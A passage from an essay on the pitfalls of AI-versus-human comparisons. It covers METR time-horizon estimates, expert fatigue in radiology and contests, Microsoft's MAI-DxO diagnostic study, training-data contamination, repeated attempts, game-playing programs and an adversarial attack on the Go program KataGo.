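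Leaving out the two engineers who hadn't finished after eight hours nearly halves the estimate. Counting their times as eight hours gives a better estimate, but it is still too low because both needed longer. The last method assumes that the logarithms of the times follow a normal distribution and finds the one that best fits three known times and two times above eight hours. It comes close to the truth here, but it assumes that the two engineers stopped because time ran out. If they stopped because they were stuck, they might never have finished, and the method would treat them as if they were only slow.

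METR tried another correction in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), adjusting a task's estimated length for the human success rate, where known, so that tasks that many people failed counted as harder. METR's current page still describes the geometric mean of successful times.

Other errors push in the opposite direction. METR says its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would take in an ordinary job, because its participants lack an employee's background knowledge. The two biases concern different people, the typical outside contractor and the experienced insider, so they may not cancel.

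When nobody completes a task, METR uses an estimate of how long it takes, usually from someone who knows the task. In notes on HCAST, one task creator distrusts these estimates more than the measured times. No human had succeeded at this person's own task, so its estimated length was based mainly on the hours a test player reported. Both the creator and the player were paid more if the number was higher, which rewarded exaggeration, though the creator says they were honest and trusts the player.

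Estimates of human completion time matter most for long tasks. METR had human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its current set, according to the set's announcement (METR, 2026). METR warns on its current page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. As AI systems solve more of the shorter tasks, their ratings depend increasingly on tasks that few people have finished, and METR (2026) reported in March that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis.

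When people quit tasks, AI can look worse or better, depending on the comparison. If dropped attempts make tasks look shorter than they are, the AI's time horizon comes out too short. If the comparison is between success rates, each person who quits counts as a failure, so the AI looks better than it would against people who persisted.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes the second kind of comparison, between the AI's success rate and that of METR's human participants on tasks of each length. METR has generally played down those human success rates, arguing that participants had too little incentive to finish long tasks. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* gives an idea of how much that objection matters. The horizon in its title, about 840,000 years, must come from extending the two success curves far beyond any task in the data. If people with better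 incentives did about twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 would match them only on tasks of up to 35.9 minutes. The forecast date for reaching human level would move only from early to late 2026, because AI systems were improving so quickly.

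## Fatigue, schedule and practice

Unlike a program, even a well-paid expert who is trying hard gets tired. Suppose a specialist judges 100 cases in one sitting, and the chance of a right answer falls steadily from 85% on the first case to 70% on the last. The specialist averages 77.5% and loses to an AI system that gets 80% right throughout, despite being more accurate than the system for the first third of the session. If the cases were split evenly across three sittings and the specialist started fresh each time, the specialist would average about 82.5% and win.

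Whether the long session is a flaw depends on the claim. If researchers claim that the AI is better at diagnosis, the result is misleading because the test measured the specialists' stamina as well as their skill. But if they claim that a hospital would make fewer mistakes by using the AI on night shifts, where specialists do read 100 cases in a row, the specialists' decline is part of the job and the AI's consistency is a real advantage. A mismatch between the test and the job can also make the humans look better than they would at work, as when a study uses rested volunteers to represent doctors at the end of a night shift.

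### How much accuracy radiologists lose

*Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) describes several experiments that compared rested and tired readers on the same kind of test. Some of the readers were residents, doctors still in specialist training.

| Readers | Task | Tired condition | Score when rested | Score when tired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 radiologists and 20 residents | Bone fractures on X-rays | After a day's work | AUC 0.885 | AUC 0.852 |
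| 22 residents | Lung nodules on CT scans | After a day's work | 79% | 75% |
| Two matched groups of 20 | Major fractures on CT scans | After eight hours' work | AUC 0.944 | AUC 0.945 |
| 5 senior radiologists and 7 residents | X-rays of bones | After an overnight shift | 0.926 | 0.806 |

These readers' performance declined little over an ordinary working day. The 22 senior radiologists who read the same lung scans as the residents showed no decline. Performance fell by 0.12 after the overnight shift, about the same as the 0.115 margin by which Google's system beat six radiologists on mammograms. The 0.12 figure is imprecise because it comes from only 12 readers, and the tasks differ, but a study that recruited its doctors straight after night duty could plausibly create a gap of that size.

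Records from ordinary practice cover far more cases but are harder to interpret. In *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* (2018), Hanna and colleagues examined 2,922,377 examinations interpreted by radiologists at a remote-reading practice and found 4,294 major errors. The errors occurred nine hours into the shift on average and peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours. Shifts with a major error averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts.

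The difference in workload looks like evidence that busy radiologists make more mistakes, but a shift with twice as many examinations also has about twice as many chances for one. The number of examinations per shift had a standard deviation of 60. If every examination carried the same small risk of error, the shifts with an error would have averaged about

(68² + 60²) / 68 ≈ 121 examinations,

which is almost exactly what Hanna and colleagues found. The timing of the errors is better evidence of fatigue, though the count for each hour also depends on how many examinations radiologists read in that hour.

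Taylor-Phillips and Stinton cite a study of 10 residents who worked more than ten hours at a stretch and read 8,062 images. Major errors occurred in 2% of their reports from the last two hours of a shift and in 1% of the earlier ones. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* (2025) gives smaller differences, with error rates of 0.13% by day and 0.14% at night for common scans, and 0.15% by day and 0.23% at night for more complex ones. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (2025) reports that the correction rate for emergency reports at one hospital was slightly lower at night. The hospital's junior radiologists had a lighter workload at night and at least 24 hours of rest before the shift.

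### Long sessions

A long test session can lower a reader's accuracy more than the working day before it. In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) reanalyzed six reader studies to see whether accuracy changed from the first case to the last. Sensitivity fell by 8 percentage points over 100 chest X-rays and by 41 points over 100 CT scans. A day's work had lowered the residents' accuracy on the same lung CT scans by only four points, and had not lowered the senior radiologists' accuracy.

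If the decline is steady, the session average is below the starting level by half the total decline, or about 4 points for the X-rays and 20 for the CT scans. Most of the studies used only a few case orders, so harder cases late in the session may explain part of the decline. The CT study also fixed the scrolling speed, so readers could not slow down when they needed to.

In a study of ordinary breast screening, however, experts' overall accuracy rose during a session that lasted more than two hours for most of them. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed 360 experts in England as they read the mammograms of 1,069,566 women. Half of the readings took about 36 seconds or less, but slower ones raised the average to 69 seconds. Over 200 women in a row, the share of cancers the experts found did not change.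 The recall rate, the percentage of women an expert wanted back for further tests, fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because there were fewer false alarms.

The women read late in a session could have been easier cases. To check this, the researchers used data from a trial in which two experts read the same batch in opposite orders, and recall rates fell for both. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women found a similar drop in false alarms, along with about 5% fewer cancers detected by the hundredth case. So long sessions may do some harm in practice, but far less than the CT experiment suggests.

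Taylor-Phillips and colleagues offer several reasons for the difference. The experts in England set their own pace and took breaks when they wanted. They also knew that a missed cancer would harm someone, whereas volunteers in an experiment know that their answers affect no patients. Researchers who fix the pace and forbid breaks to make a test uniform may cause fatigue that the same experts would not have at work.

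### Warm-up and unfamiliar equipment

Experts can also do badly at the start. In English screening, recall rates were highest in the first cases after a break, and highest of all at the beginning of the working day. In the 2014 reanalysis, readers' sensitivity rose by 15 points and their specificity by 8 over the shortest sessions, which had only 27 mammograms. If the rise was steady, their average sensitivity was 7 or 8 points below the level they reached by the end, so a short test can underestimate experts too. The readers may have been adjusting to an artificial set of cases, 41% of them cancers, which would lower their scores in a test but not at work.

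Unfamiliar software has a similar effect, and researchers often change the software when they test people. The example wording in *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes a developer who turned an AI test into a survey with text boxes so that humans could take it. Under the standard, developers should also report how long people actually spent on a typical question and any sign that they were poorly motivated. A weak human baseline could lead a developer to overstate the danger of a model.

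In *Take a break*, a study of three-dimensional mammograms, Partridge, Taib and colleagues (2023) brought their equipment to the readers' own screening centers. The readers had all the usual tools for adjusting the images and began with two practice cases that did not count.

Two practice cases are enough to learn the controls, but some skills take much longer. DeepMind's Atari tester practiced each game for about two hours, while its DQN program trained on the equivalent of about 38 days of play per game. The comparison fairly measured what a trained program can do, but the tester was close to a beginner.

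### Twenty days against Libratus

The four professionals who played Libratus in January 2017 had years of experience, but the match lasted 20 days. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"* (2017), the players agreed to more hands than in 2015 to make a statistically significant result more likely, and fit them in by playing more days and two tables at once. The announced hours were 11 a.m. to about 7 p.m., but later accounts put the playing day at about 11 hours. This would lower the players' average pay from the $310 an hour implied by the announced schedule to about $227.

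TribLive's *Rematch of brains vs. poker bots under way at Rivers Casino* (2017) gives the quota as 1,500 hands per player per day, or one every 26 seconds over 11 hours. The 2015 Claudico match had the same daily quota, but it had only 13 days of play, and Carnegie Mellon University set aside a day for rest. The 20-day Libratus schedule had no room for a rest day, because each player had to play 30,000 hands, which takes exactly 20 days at that rate.

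The players also reviewed each day's hands together at night, looking for weaknesses in the program, and lost sleep doing so. Libratus used the same hours to repair those weaknesses, with what Brown and Sandholm (*Libratus*, 2017) call a self-improving module. Jimmy Chou, one of the four players, said during the match that "the bot gets better and better every day."

Libratus's margin did grow. *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player* (Spice and Allen, 2017) reports that it led by $459,154 after 49,240 hands, at the end of the ninth day. Its final lead was $1,766,250 after 120,000 hands. With a big blind of $100, the first 49,240 hands and the remaining 70,760 compare as follows.

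| Period | Hands | Hands per player per day | Libratus's margin (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 9 | 49,240 | 1,368 | 93 |
| Days 10 to 20 | 70,760 | 1,608 | 185 |

The players had fallen behind schedule, so they had to play 18% more hands per day in the second period, when they were presumably more tired. Libratus's margin was twice as large in that period. The nightly repairs could have caused the increase as easily as fatigue, and luck could have too. The margins in the two periods differ by 92 mbb, and the noise in the full match implies a standard error of about 80 mbb for that difference.

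The schedule therefore adds some doubt about the size of Libratus's lead, but less about who was better, because the program was ahead by 93 mbb per hand during the first nine days. That figure alone is too noisy to be statistically significant. Spreading the same hands over more weeks would have been fairer, but it would also have given Libratus more nights to repair its strategy.

### The AtCoder finals of 2025 and 2026

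The AtCoder World Tour Finals, an annual programming contest in Tokyo, provide something close to a natural experiment on fatigue, because the organizers changed the schedule between two matches of the same kind. In the heuristic division, finalists write programs for an optimization problem that is impractical to solve exactly, and the best score wins. An OpenAI system competed in both years.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
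|---|---|---|
| Length | Ten hours | Two days, with no submissions from 22:00 to 08:00 |
| Problems | One | One |
| First prize | 500,000 yen | 1,000,000 yen, plus 600,000 for beating the AI |
| Winner | Przemysław Dębiak | OpenAI's system |

In 2025 Dębiak, a former OpenAI employee who competes as Psyho, scored about 1.81 trillion points to the system's 1.65 trillion, a lead of about 9.5%. Dębiak and the system used identical hardware, according to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025). In PC Gamer's *Humanity has prevailed for now, says former OpenAI employee* (2025), Dębiak says he was "completely exhausted" after ten hours of sleep in three days.

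Fatigue doesn't cast doubt on Dębiak's win, since he would probably have won by more if he had been rested. But it could have helped the AI beat all the other finalists. The AI led for most of the ten hours before Dębiak overtook it near the end, so the extra hours of thinking evidently helped him more than tiredness hurt him.

The 2026 finals included a night when nobody could submit. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), the rule covered only submissions, so contestants could still stay up coding and programs could keep computing. The organizers also chose a problem designed to help humans succeed, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). OpenAI's system still won by a wide margin. Dębiak guessed that the humans would have needed at least a few more days of work to match its score, but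 stressed that this was hard to predict.

If fatigue had been the humans' main handicap, they should have done better in 2026, but they did much worse, so fatigue is a poor explanation for their defeat. The comparison is imperfect because the problem and OpenAI's system changed along with the schedule. The change in the system was probably decisive. Borys Minaiev, who works on OpenAI's reasoning models, said that six months earlier the company could not have solved most of the problems in the 2026 algorithm division.

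The problems in that division have exact solutions, and its final took place the next day. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system solved all five problems for 8,300 points. The best of the 12 human finalists scored 4,300, and none of them solved problems C or E in the seven hours.

The order of events is also evidence against fatigue as the explanation for the system's lead. After two hours, when the humans were still fairly fresh, the system had solved three problems, including C, and no human had solved more than one. It solved D about three hours after the start, and E later still. The system did its slowest work late in the contest, when the humans were most tired, but it already had a clear lead by then.

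The algorithm final had five problems, but the heuristic final had only one. Some problems suit an AI system better than others, and we can't measure how much from a single problem. Two finals a year apart provide only two problems, far too few to estimate how often the system would beat the best humans.

An ordinary AtCoder contest shows how much one result can mislead. On December 14, 2025, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI came first in a four-hour heuristic contest with 804 human participants, at a cost of about $1,300. But Sakana AI's *First AI Agent to Win a Competitive Optimization Programming Contest* reports that the agent's rating over all its contests was equal to 66th place among active users. Four hours is too short for fatigue to explain much. Longer contests tire people but also give them time to catch up, and Yoichi Iwata, who oversees these contests at AtCoder,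 observed that the agent had done best in short ones, where its speed at writing and testing programs counts most.

OpenAI sponsored the finals in both years. AtCoder scores the entries by running them on test inputs, so a sponsor has little opportunity to influence the scores, and the 2026 heuristic problem reportedly favored the humans. But a company can choose which contests its system enters. OpenAI stayed out of the algorithm division in 2025, when its models were not good enough to compete, and entered in 2026. Public matches are therefore likely to overrepresent contests in which the AI has a good chance.

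### Designing the session

The simplest remedy for fatigue is to make sessions no longer than those experts work in practice and let the experts set their own pace. Compulsory breaks seem to matter less. Partridge and colleagues compared 21 readers who took breaks with 24 who did not, in sessions averaging about 106 minutes of reading. The readers who took breaks reported less fatigue and their eyes showed fewer signs of it, but both groups were 87% accurate. The two groups came mostly from different screening centers, so the comparison was not randomized.

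Researchers should also give each reader the cases in a different random order. A fixed order puts the same cases last for everyone, and those cases will look harder than they are. Random order spreads the effect of fatigue evenly over the cases, but it doesn't raise the readers' average score, so researchers still need to test for a decline. The 2014 reanalysis used a model of roughly this form:

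log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × position + c × disease + d × position × disease + reader effect

Here p is the probability of a right answer, position is the case's place in the session, and disease is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. The reader effect allows for differences in skill between readers. The slope for healthy cases is b, and the slope for diseased cases is b + d. If b + d is negative, readers miss more disease as the session goes on. If b is positive at the same time, they may have become more reluctant to report disease, which is a different problem from tiredness.

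Small studies can easily miss a decline. *Measuring reader fatigue in the interpretation of screening digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT)* found no significant effect of case order when 23 readers judged 40 cases, but the 95% confidence interval for the slope ran from −0.014 to 0.029 per case. At the lower end, a reader who started at 87% accuracy would finish at about 80%. In the study by Partridge and colleagues, the median sensitivity of readers without a break fell from 100% in the first half to 90% in the second (p = 0.09).

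A study in which human performance clearly declines can still be useful if it reports two human baselines, one from the fresh part of the session and one from the whole session. In the example of the specialist who fell from 85% to 70%, the AI at 80% would lose to the fresh baseline and beat the whole-session one, and readers could see which baseline applies to the job they have in mind.

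## Tools, information and repeated attempts

A study's rules can put even a rested and well-paid expert at a disadvantage, including when they are the same for both sides. If a study forbids everyone to consult references, the specialists lose the textbooks and search engines they use at work. A language model loses much less, because it learned from a large part of the medical literature during training. Giving each side one hour can be just as uneven, since a program can make a thousand attempts in parallel in that time.

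### How Microsoft tested MAI-DxO

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) compares Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with physicians. Its benchmark consists of 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The journal selects these cases for teaching, so most are hard. Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The participant, human or AI, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to one diagnosis.

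A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals only what the participant asks for. In early trials it replied "Not Available" when the file had no result for a test, so participants could tell that they were on the wrong track. Nori and colleagues therefore had it invent a plausible result instead. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as problematic and judged that none gave away the diagnosis.

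The test also assigns a cost to each diagnosis, to discourage participants from ordering everything. A round of questions counts as a physician visit and costs $300. Software translates each test order into a standard billing code and looks up the price in a 2023 list from a large American health system. A language model estimates the price for the fewer than 2% of tests without a match.

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. For example, one keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, and another argues against the leading one. In the most accurate version, several panels work on the same case separately, and a further panel chooses the final diagnosis.

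The human baseline came from 21 physicians in the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years of experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They typed their requests to the same Gatekeeper and could not use search engines, language models or other online medical sources. They had no time limit, but Nori and colleagues asked them to complete as many cases as they could. On average, they completed 36 cases and spent 11.8 minutes on each, about seven hours in total.

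| Participant | Correct diagnoses | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the AI figures cover all 304. The AI tended to do better on those 56, so the mismatch did not help it. The best physician got 41% right, which was below GPT-4o's score.

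Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* presented the results to the public in June 2025. Press reports, such as The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, often combined the 85% accuracy with the lower costs. But these came from different versions of the system. The version that got 85.5% right spent 2.4 times as much on each patient as the physicians did, and the version that spent less than the physicians got 79.9% right.

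### What the physicians could look up

The Stack pointed out that the physicians had worked without textbooks, colleagues or specialists. Nori and colleagues gave two reasons for banning online searches. The original cases are online, so a physician with a search engine might find the answer. Some search engines also show AI-generated summaries, and the study was meant to measure the physicians' own ability. The researchers acknowledged that physicians are free to use such sources at work, and called their human baseline a first-order approximation.

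In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected that bold claims about the system rested on research that had not been peer reviewed. That objection no longer applied after *Science* published a new version of the study on October 22, 2026. The new version included physicians who could use references and a second set of more typical cases from emergency departments. Mercer (2026) gives the main results in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*.

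| Test | Physicians | MAI-DxO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, complex cases, no references | 19.9% | 79.9% | 4.0 |
| 2026, complex cases, no references | 22% | 83% | 3.8 |
| 2026, complex cases, textbooks and online references | 36% | 83% | 2.3 |
| 2026, emergency cases | 47% | 80% | 1.7 |

References raised the physicians' score by 14 points and closed nearly a quarter of the gap, so the ban on them accounted for only part of the AI's lead. The fear that physicians would find the published answers also seems exaggerated, since a group that had found most of them would have scored far above 36%. Lapid (2026), in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, described the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians with textbooks and the internet, which is a more modest and better headline than "four times".

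The *Science* study still had no specialists. A primary care physician who suspects a rare cancer refers the patient to an oncologist, but the doctors in the test couldn't do that. Nori and colleagues recruited only generalists because the cases span so many fields, and they argue that nobody could expect one doctor to master them all. They ask whether such a system should be compared with an individual physician or a whole hospital team, and leave the question open. The study compares a simulated panel of doctors only with real doctors working alone, so it can't show whether the panel would beat a real panel.

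Other critics asked how much of the success was due to MAI-DxO. Yeşil (2026), in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, attributes the gains largely to the underlying language models, and the figures mostly support this. In 2025, o3 alone was 58.7 points ahead of the physicians, and the five-doctor panel without a budget limit added 3.3 points. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reports a similar pattern for GPT-5, which scored 78.9% alone and about four points more with MAI-DxO. The panel helped GPT-5.5 much more on the complex cases, raising its score from 72% to almost 87%, but added nothing on the emergency cases. Microsoft replied that it is natural for accuracy gains to shrink as models approach the maximum, and that the system also reduces costs.

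Yeşil also objects that simulated case files lack the noise and missing data of a real hospital. The Gatekeeper makes this worse by supplying a clean result for every test ordered. Physicians also had to work by typing, without seeing the patient, as a language model does. Microsoft plans to address this in a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will receive normal care and also interact with the system.

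### Who grades the answers

Two people can describe the same disease in different words, so someone must decide whether a diagnosis matches the official one. Graders who know which answers came from the AI may unintentionally favor or penalize it. Blinding the graders prevents this, but they can often recognize a language model by its style, so a careful study also rewrites all answers in the same format.

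In the 2025 study, o3 graded the diagnoses and also powered the best versions of MAI-DxO. This could bias the scores, because Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that language models tend to rate their own text higher than other text. o3 scored each diagnosis from 1 to 5 using rules that physicians wrote. A score of 4 or above counted as correct, meaning any errors were too small to change the patient's treatment much.

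Physicians at Microsoft checked the grader on 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 of the human ones. They disagreed with only five of the 112 grades, and thought four of those were too strict. Nori and colleagues don't say whether this check was blinded, and the physicians worked for the company that built the system. Bias in a handful of grades couldn't produce a gap of 60 points, but it would matter a great deal in a study where the two sides are three points apart.

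### From the test set to the clinic

Physicians may also perform differently in a study than they do at work. In 2008 David Gur and colleagues asked nine radiologists to judge mammograms they had already read in the clinic, mixed with others they had not seen. The radiologists had done significantly better on average in the clinic, and had differed less from one another. Gur and colleagues called this the "laboratory" effect. A reader study can therefore underestimate doctors' performance and exaggerate the differences between them, which makes its confidence intervals too wide.

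One likely reason is that no patient is at risk, as in the fatigue experiments. Another is the mix of cases. In Google's mammography study, 1.6% of the British women had cancer, but researchers often fill half of a test set with cancer cases so that they have enough cancers to measure sensitivity.

In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe measured how much more often radiologists miss cancer when it is rare. They added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

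This bias favors the humans, unlike the laboratory effect. Radiologists who expect to find cancer flag more cases, so they catch more cancers but also raise more false alarms. Evans and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to this shift in how readily readers report disease, not to a change in how well they see it. In an earlier experiment that fits this explanation, Gur's group varied disease frequency between 2% and 28% and found no measurable change in AUC, which does not depend on where readers set the threshold. AUC is therefore the safer measure for a test set with many diseased cases, while sensitivity and specificity from such a set may not hold in practice.

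A change in how common the disease is can also reverse the result, even if neither side changes its behavior. Suppose a radiologist has 75% sensitivity and 96% specificity, an AI system has 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and each judges 1,000 women.

| | Radiologist | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions if 500 women have cancer | 855 | 925 |
| Correct decisions if 16 women have cancer | 957 | 901 |
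| Share of flagged women with cancer, if 500 have it | 95% | 90% |
| Share of flagged women with cancer, if 16 have it | 23% | 13% |

The AI is much more accurate than the radiologist on the test set but less accurate in the clinic, where it finds three more cancers and raises 59 more false alarms. Whether finding those cancers justifies the false alarms is a medical judgment that can't be made from the percentage of correct answers.

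MAI-DxO's complex cases are an extreme example, because every patient in them had a real and usually rare disease. The test doesn't penalize a system for always favoring rare diagnoses, but in a clinic such a system could send many healthy patients for needless biopsies. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure false positives. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, and MAI-DxO's lead there was 33 points, compared with 47 on the complex cases.

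### Test questions in the training data

A language model may have seen a test's questions and answers during training. If it memorized a share m of the questions and gets a share a of the others right, its score is

score = m + (1 − m) × a

In the invented test from the opening section, the AI scored 78 and the average specialist 70. If the AI had memorized 20 of the 100 questions, it would have gotten 58 of the other 80 right, or 72.5%, so most of its lead would have come from memorization.

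The rules of the 2025 MAI-DxO study could have created this problem, because they kept physicians from finding published cases that a model might already have been trained on. Nori and colleagues accept that some cases could have reached the training data despite the journal's paywall. Partly for this reason, they held back the 56 cases from 2024 and 2025, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. The system did at least as well on these as on the older cases, so memorization is a poor explanation for the 2025 result.

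This kind of check stops working as new models appear. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, so its developer could have trained it on every case in the set. Without MAI-DxO, it did worse than GPT-5 on the complex cases, which would be surprising if it had memorized the answers, but the comparison is indirect. The most reliable solution is to use unpublished cases, just as contest organizers use unpublished problems.

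### Many attempts and large computers

If a program has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its probability of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 30% | 97% | over 99.9% |

A program that fails nine times in ten will almost certainly succeed at least once in a hundred independent attempts. But attempts by one model are seldom independent, so this calculation often overstates the benefit of repeated attempts. If a model that solves 30% of problems has a 30% chance on each one, ten attempts would solve 97% of them. If it always solves the same 30% and never the rest, ten attempts would gain nothing. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases.

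Extra attempts also help only if someone or something can recognize the right answer. In 2021 OpenAI tested a version of Codex, an early programming model, on short coding problems. It solved 37.7% of them with one attempt each. With 100 attempts per problem, at least one was right for 77.5% of the problems. But when the researchers chose one of the 100 without running the tests, by taking the answer the model gave the highest average probability per word fragment, they solved only 44.5%. Counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right therefore measures how well a program does when it can check its attempts against the correct answers.

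Programming contests supply part of the missing check, because contestants can run their code and the judging system scores each submission. NVIDIA's olympiad system generated 1,800 candidate solutions per problem, and it could therefore filter them with its own tests and submit only the best. The students had the same limit on submissions, but the rules did not limit attempts before submission, and no student could write that many solutions.

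Diagnosis has no such check, and the gain is smaller. One MAI-DxO panel got 81.9% of the cases right. If a second panel's errors had been independent, at least one of the two would have been right in 1 − 0.181² = 96.7% of cases. The version with several panels reached 85.5%, so either the panels must have made many of the same mistakes or the final panel must often have picked the wrong answer.

More computing power can also make a single attempt stronger. DeepMind reported in 2016 that AlphaGo running on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors beat the same program on a single machine in 77% of games. A claim about AlphaGo is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the hardware. But a win doesn't always require a large budget. Brown and Sandholm estimated that training the poker program Pluribus would cost about $144 at cloud prices, and it played on two ordinary processors.

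### Judging the machine with everything it can use

There is a good argument against limiting the machine at all. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system will run it with all its panels and computing power, so a test that allows it one attempt doesn't reflect how it will be used on patients. Nori and colleagues put the cost of running the model at about 15 cents per case, which is negligible next to the cost of the medical tests, so there is little reason to stop at one attempt. Limits make more sense when researchers want to isolate a skill, as when DeepMind restricted how fast its StarCraft program could act so that it couldn't win by clicking faster.

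But physicians also have textbooks, colleagues and specialists in practice, so a study that gives the machine everything it would have in use should do the same for them. The 2025 study gave the machine its full equipment but tested the physicians unaided. Either choice is defensible alone, but together they show neither which has more unaided ability nor which would do better in practice. The 2026 version was a fairer test of practice because it allowed references, and it would be fairer still if physicians could refer patients to specialists, with the real cost of referrals counted.

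AI itself is the hardest tool to classify, because many physicians now use language models at work. If a study allows these models, the human baseline partly measures the model, but if it bans them, the result applies only to physicians who work without AI, and fewer do so each year. A study can avoid the choice by testing physicians alone, AI alone and physicians with AI.

In a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, Goh and colleagues compared those who had GPT-4 with those who had only conventional references, using written cases based on real patients. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points more than the physicians without it. Access to a strong tool evidently isn't enough, and the physicians might have done better with training in how to use it. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) includes the trial in its supplement and warns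 that most such studies use simulated cases and don't establish safety or effectiveness in real care.

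## What later tests did to the headline claims

A flaw in a study doesn't show that its conclusion is wrong. AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol was weak evidence that a program had surpassed the best human players, but a year later AlphaGo clearly had. Other claims shrank under longer or more realistic tests, and some have not yet had a suitable test.

### StarCraft and Dota 2

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which two players build armies and fight, each seeing only the area near their own units. In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar won all ten of its games against two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz. The 95% confidence interval for its win rate starts at 69%, so luck doesn't explain the result.

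The rules partly explain this. Every game used the same map and the same one of the game's three races, which was not the race Wünsch usually played. Human players see the map through a small window that they have to move around, while AlphaStar saw everything its units could see at once. It averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either professional, but DeepMind's speed limit allowed bursts of up to 600 a minute over five seconds, and the program wasted no actions in them. DeepMind also entered a different version of AlphaStar in each game, so the professionals couldn't apply what they learned in one game to the next.

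In January 2019 Komincz played a live game against a version of AlphaStar that had to move its camera around the map, as human players do. He repeatedly flew a few units to the back of its base. Each time, AlphaStar brought its whole army back, and Komincz used the delay to build the force that beat it.

DeepMind then tightened the rules. AlphaStar had to use the movable window, could make at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, and played all three races. It played anonymously on the public European server, which matches players of similar rating. The final version won 61 of 90 games and was rated above 99.8% of active ranked players. The leading professionals were rated higher, so AlphaStar was not superhuman under these rules.

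In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's bases, and each player controls one character. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, had a more uneven record.

| Program and date | Opponents | Conditions | Program's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, December 2018 | Two professionals | One race, one map, view of the whole map | 10–0 |
| AlphaStar, January 2019 | Komincz | The same, with a movable window | 0–1 |
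| AlphaStar, 2019 | Players on the public server | All races, movable window, stricter speed limit | 61–29 |
| OpenAI Five, early August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 18 characters | 2–1 |
| OpenAI Five, late August 2018 | Two professional teams | 18 characters | 0–2 |
| OpenAI Five, April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 17 of 117 characters | 2–0 |
| OpenAI Five, April 2019 | Teams from the public | 17 characters | 7,215–42 |

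Two wins out of two against OG are weak evidence, since the lower end of the interval is only 16%. The public games are better evidence of strength, although most of the opponents were far below professional level. Only 29 teams won any games, but they won 42 in total, so some teams beat the program more than once. The public could play it for a few days, and nobody knows how many more teams would have learned to win in a month.

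OpenAI Five beat the champions at a reduced version of Dota 2, and OpenAI retired it without testing it on the full game. The small pool of characters matters more than the number of games, because professional teams prepare for well over a hundred characters and choosing them is a large part of the contest.

### How amateurs beat a superhuman Go program

Go programs kept improving after AlphaGo, and by 2022 the strongest one that anyone could download was KataGo. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues tried to beat it by training a second program, the adversary, which played only against a fixed copy of KataGo and was rewarded for winning. When choosing a move, the adversary could use KataGo's own network to predict the reply.

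Their first attack on KataGo, in late 2022, exploited a scoring rule. The adversary secured one corner and scattered weak stones across the rest of the board. KataGo treated the weak stones as captured and passed, which ended the game, but the computer rules counted them as alive, so the adversary won. Go players objected that this was a dispute over scoring, not a win at Go, because human players would have removed the weak stones.

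That objection doesn't apply to the second attack. The adversary builds a small living group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo apparently treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save, and loses a large part of the board. This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings strong enough to beat any human, and still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move.

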